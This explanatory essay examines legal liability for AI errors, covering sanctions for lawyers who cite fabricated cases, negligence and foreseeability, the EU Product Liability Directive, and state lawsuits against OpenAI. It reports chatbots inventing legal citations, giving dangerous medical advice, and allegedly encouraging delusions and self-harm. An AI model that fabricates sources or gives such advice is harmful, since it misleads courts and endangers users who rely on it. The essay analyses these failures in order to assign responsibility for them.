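Some people may not even realise that they are relying on AI. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the passage quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

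Fines may also be too small to change a busy lawyer's habits. Suppose that checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, that 2% of unchecked briefs cite a fake case, and that someone notices half of those. If the fine is $5,000, skipping the check saves $300 and costs an average of $50 in fines. These figures are invented. Most lawyers also probably fear for their reputation more than they fear the fine.

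Checking that a cited case exists can miss subtler errors, such as a wrong description of what the case says. Somebody has to read the case to catch those. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained about invented quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying its citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

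### Negligence, defects and foreseeability

Sanctions don't compensate a client who loses a lawsuit, or a patient who follows bad advice. Compensation usually depends on negligence or product liability. Negligence concerns conduct. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

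B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a €20,000 check would remove a 5% chance of a €1 million injury, it is negligent to skip it, because P × L is €50,000. The difficulty with uneven systems is that nobody may know P for a failure that no one has imagined.

A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, because whether a product is defective depends on the product itself. Broadly, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may expect. Some American courts also ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

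Developers know that language models invent sources and sometimes give opposite advice in response to nearly identical messages, but they could not have known that a particular user in the Oxford study, describing the symptoms of a brain bleed, would be told to lie down in a dark room. It is unclear whether that failure counts as foreseeable.

Two British cases from the 1960s show how a court could answer either way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him. The House of Lords found the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a lid fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid instead set off a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible, and the eruption burned a worker. The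 court held that the employer was not liable.

Whether a failure counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Nearly every case is foreseeable if the harm is "a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice," but a description as narrow as "this model misjudges this headache in this wording" excludes almost all cases the developer hasn't already found. A developer would argue that the broad description makes it liable for every mistake, since every model makes some.

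The broad description seems more reasonable, and the developer's objection is weaker than it looks. Foreseeability is only one part of negligence. The injured person must also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, though it need not target the particular failure. For example, a chatbot that always tells people with a sudden severe headache how to get emergency help would protect them from many wrong answers that nobody predicted. If no reasonable precaution would have helped, the developer was not negligent, and the question becomes whether the product was defective.

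### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into their own laws, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. When a company builds a faulty medical product on someone else's model, the model's supplier can also be liable if the model was defective.

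The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client whose lawyer cited fake cases could not claim under it, and neither could someone the supermarket's chatbot wrongly rejected.

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard to do without access to the model. The directive eases this in several steps:

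1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

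The company can rebut each presumption.

A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software, that time includes the period in which the company still controls the product, for example through updates. Member states may exclude the defence for some types of product.

This defence again raises the question of whether it is enough to know about a kind of failure, or whether the particular instance must also be detectable. A close parallel is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on blood transfusions decided under the earlier directive. The defendants knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could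 detect the virus in a particular bag. If courts in the EU took the same view, a company could not use the defence for invented drug interactions, because language models are known to invent things. The defence might still succeed for a new kind of failure.

The analogy is imperfect because patients had no reason to expect infected blood, while many people know that chatbots make mistakes. A company could argue that they therefore expect less, so a well-known failure may be harder to call a defect even though it is easier to foresee. The directive limits this argument because its test is the safety people are *entitled* to expect. A general warning also can't by itself make a defective product safe.

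A developer might also try to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot worked properly as software and merely supplied wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise distinguishes software from information. It would be strange to accept this argument for a product whose main function is to produce answers, but courts have not yet settled the point.

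### The suits against OpenAI

American states are approaching the problem through existing law. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* contrasts Europe's legislation with the product liability and consumer protection suits that state attorneys general bring. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI.

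The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and they mention poor tax advice among the harms. The states still have to prove these allegations.

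OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It also says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies, and that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm and violence (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

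Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn, as well as deceptive practices. It alleges that advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnosing mechanical problems without disclosing that ChatGPT can be wrong. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert (2026)).

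Florida also cites the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. This slightly misstates the study, in which much of the failure arose in the conversations between the models and their users. OpenAI could therefore blame the users, but Florida could answer that ChatGPT is made for conversations with the public.

A deception claim largely avoids the problem of foreseeing a particular failure. Under Florida's law, as the attorney general describes it, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The state can make that case by showing that the company advertised general competence while knowing the system was unreliable in some areas. But a company can avoid such a claim by promising less, without making its product any safer.

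### Who can prevent the failure

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. With AI, who that is differs from one failure to the next.

| | What they can observe | What they can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Failures across many users | Retrain the model, add checks, publish weaknesses | Knowledge of each workplace |
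| Deployer | Its own cases and their outcomes | Test on those cases, restrict uses, organise review | Access to the model's inner workings |
| User | The case at hand | Supply missing facts, look up a source | Often, the skill to recognise a mistake |

When a hospital's scanner produces unusual images, the hospital, as the deployer, is best placed to catch the AI system's errors, because only it has those images and can compare the system's results with what happened to the patients. When a member of the public asks an AI system about a headache, the developer is much better placed to catch errors than the user, who is asking because they don't know the answer.

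Lawyers can check for fabricated citations, but software could also look up every citation before anyone files the document. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work, and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. A company that sells an AI system for legal research could run such a check on every answer. That would also protect people who represent themselves, who aren't subject to professional discipline. The lawyer would still be the right person to check whether a real case supports the argument.

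The law can make several parties responsible at once. The AI Act moves provider duties to a company that gives a chatbot a high-risk purpose. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then divide the cost among themselves. This means the victim doesn't have to work out whose fault it was. But shared responsibility can also make everyone less careful, if a developer relies on a hospital's reviewers and the reviewers assume that the developer has tested the system.

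### Insurance and disclosure

Insurance can pay victims even when the company at fault could not afford to, and insurers can offer lower premiums to customers who take precautions, such as checking citations. To set premiums, insurers need a record of past losses. Charlotin's database is a start for insuring lawyers, since it shows who gets caught and how courts respond, but few other fields have anything comparable.

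AI failures are harder to insure when many firms use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20, or €2 million. If all the firms use one model and a bad update makes them fail together once in a hundred years, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes €100 million in a single year. Insurers may cap what they pay or refuse to cover AI, which would leave victims dependent on the firms' own money.

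Governments could also require developers to disclose the areas in which they know a model is weak. A pharmacy that was told a chatbot often miscounts objects in pictures, for example, would know not to use it to count tablets. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it applies to all of them. Disclosure would also make disputes easier to settle. A pharmacy that ignored the warning about counting could hardly call the failure unforeseeable, and a developer that concealed a known weakness would have little defence.

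A developer might respond by testing less, so that it has less to disclose, or by publishing hundreds of warnings that nobody reads. Legislators could reduce the first problem by judging developers on what reasonable testing would have found, and the second by requiring the product to show a warning when someone starts the kind of task it covers. Neither measure would help with failures that nobody has found yet. For those, they have to choose who bears the loss. There is a good argument for placing it on the companies that sell the system, because they profit from its use and can spread the cost across their customers, which a single patient can't do.
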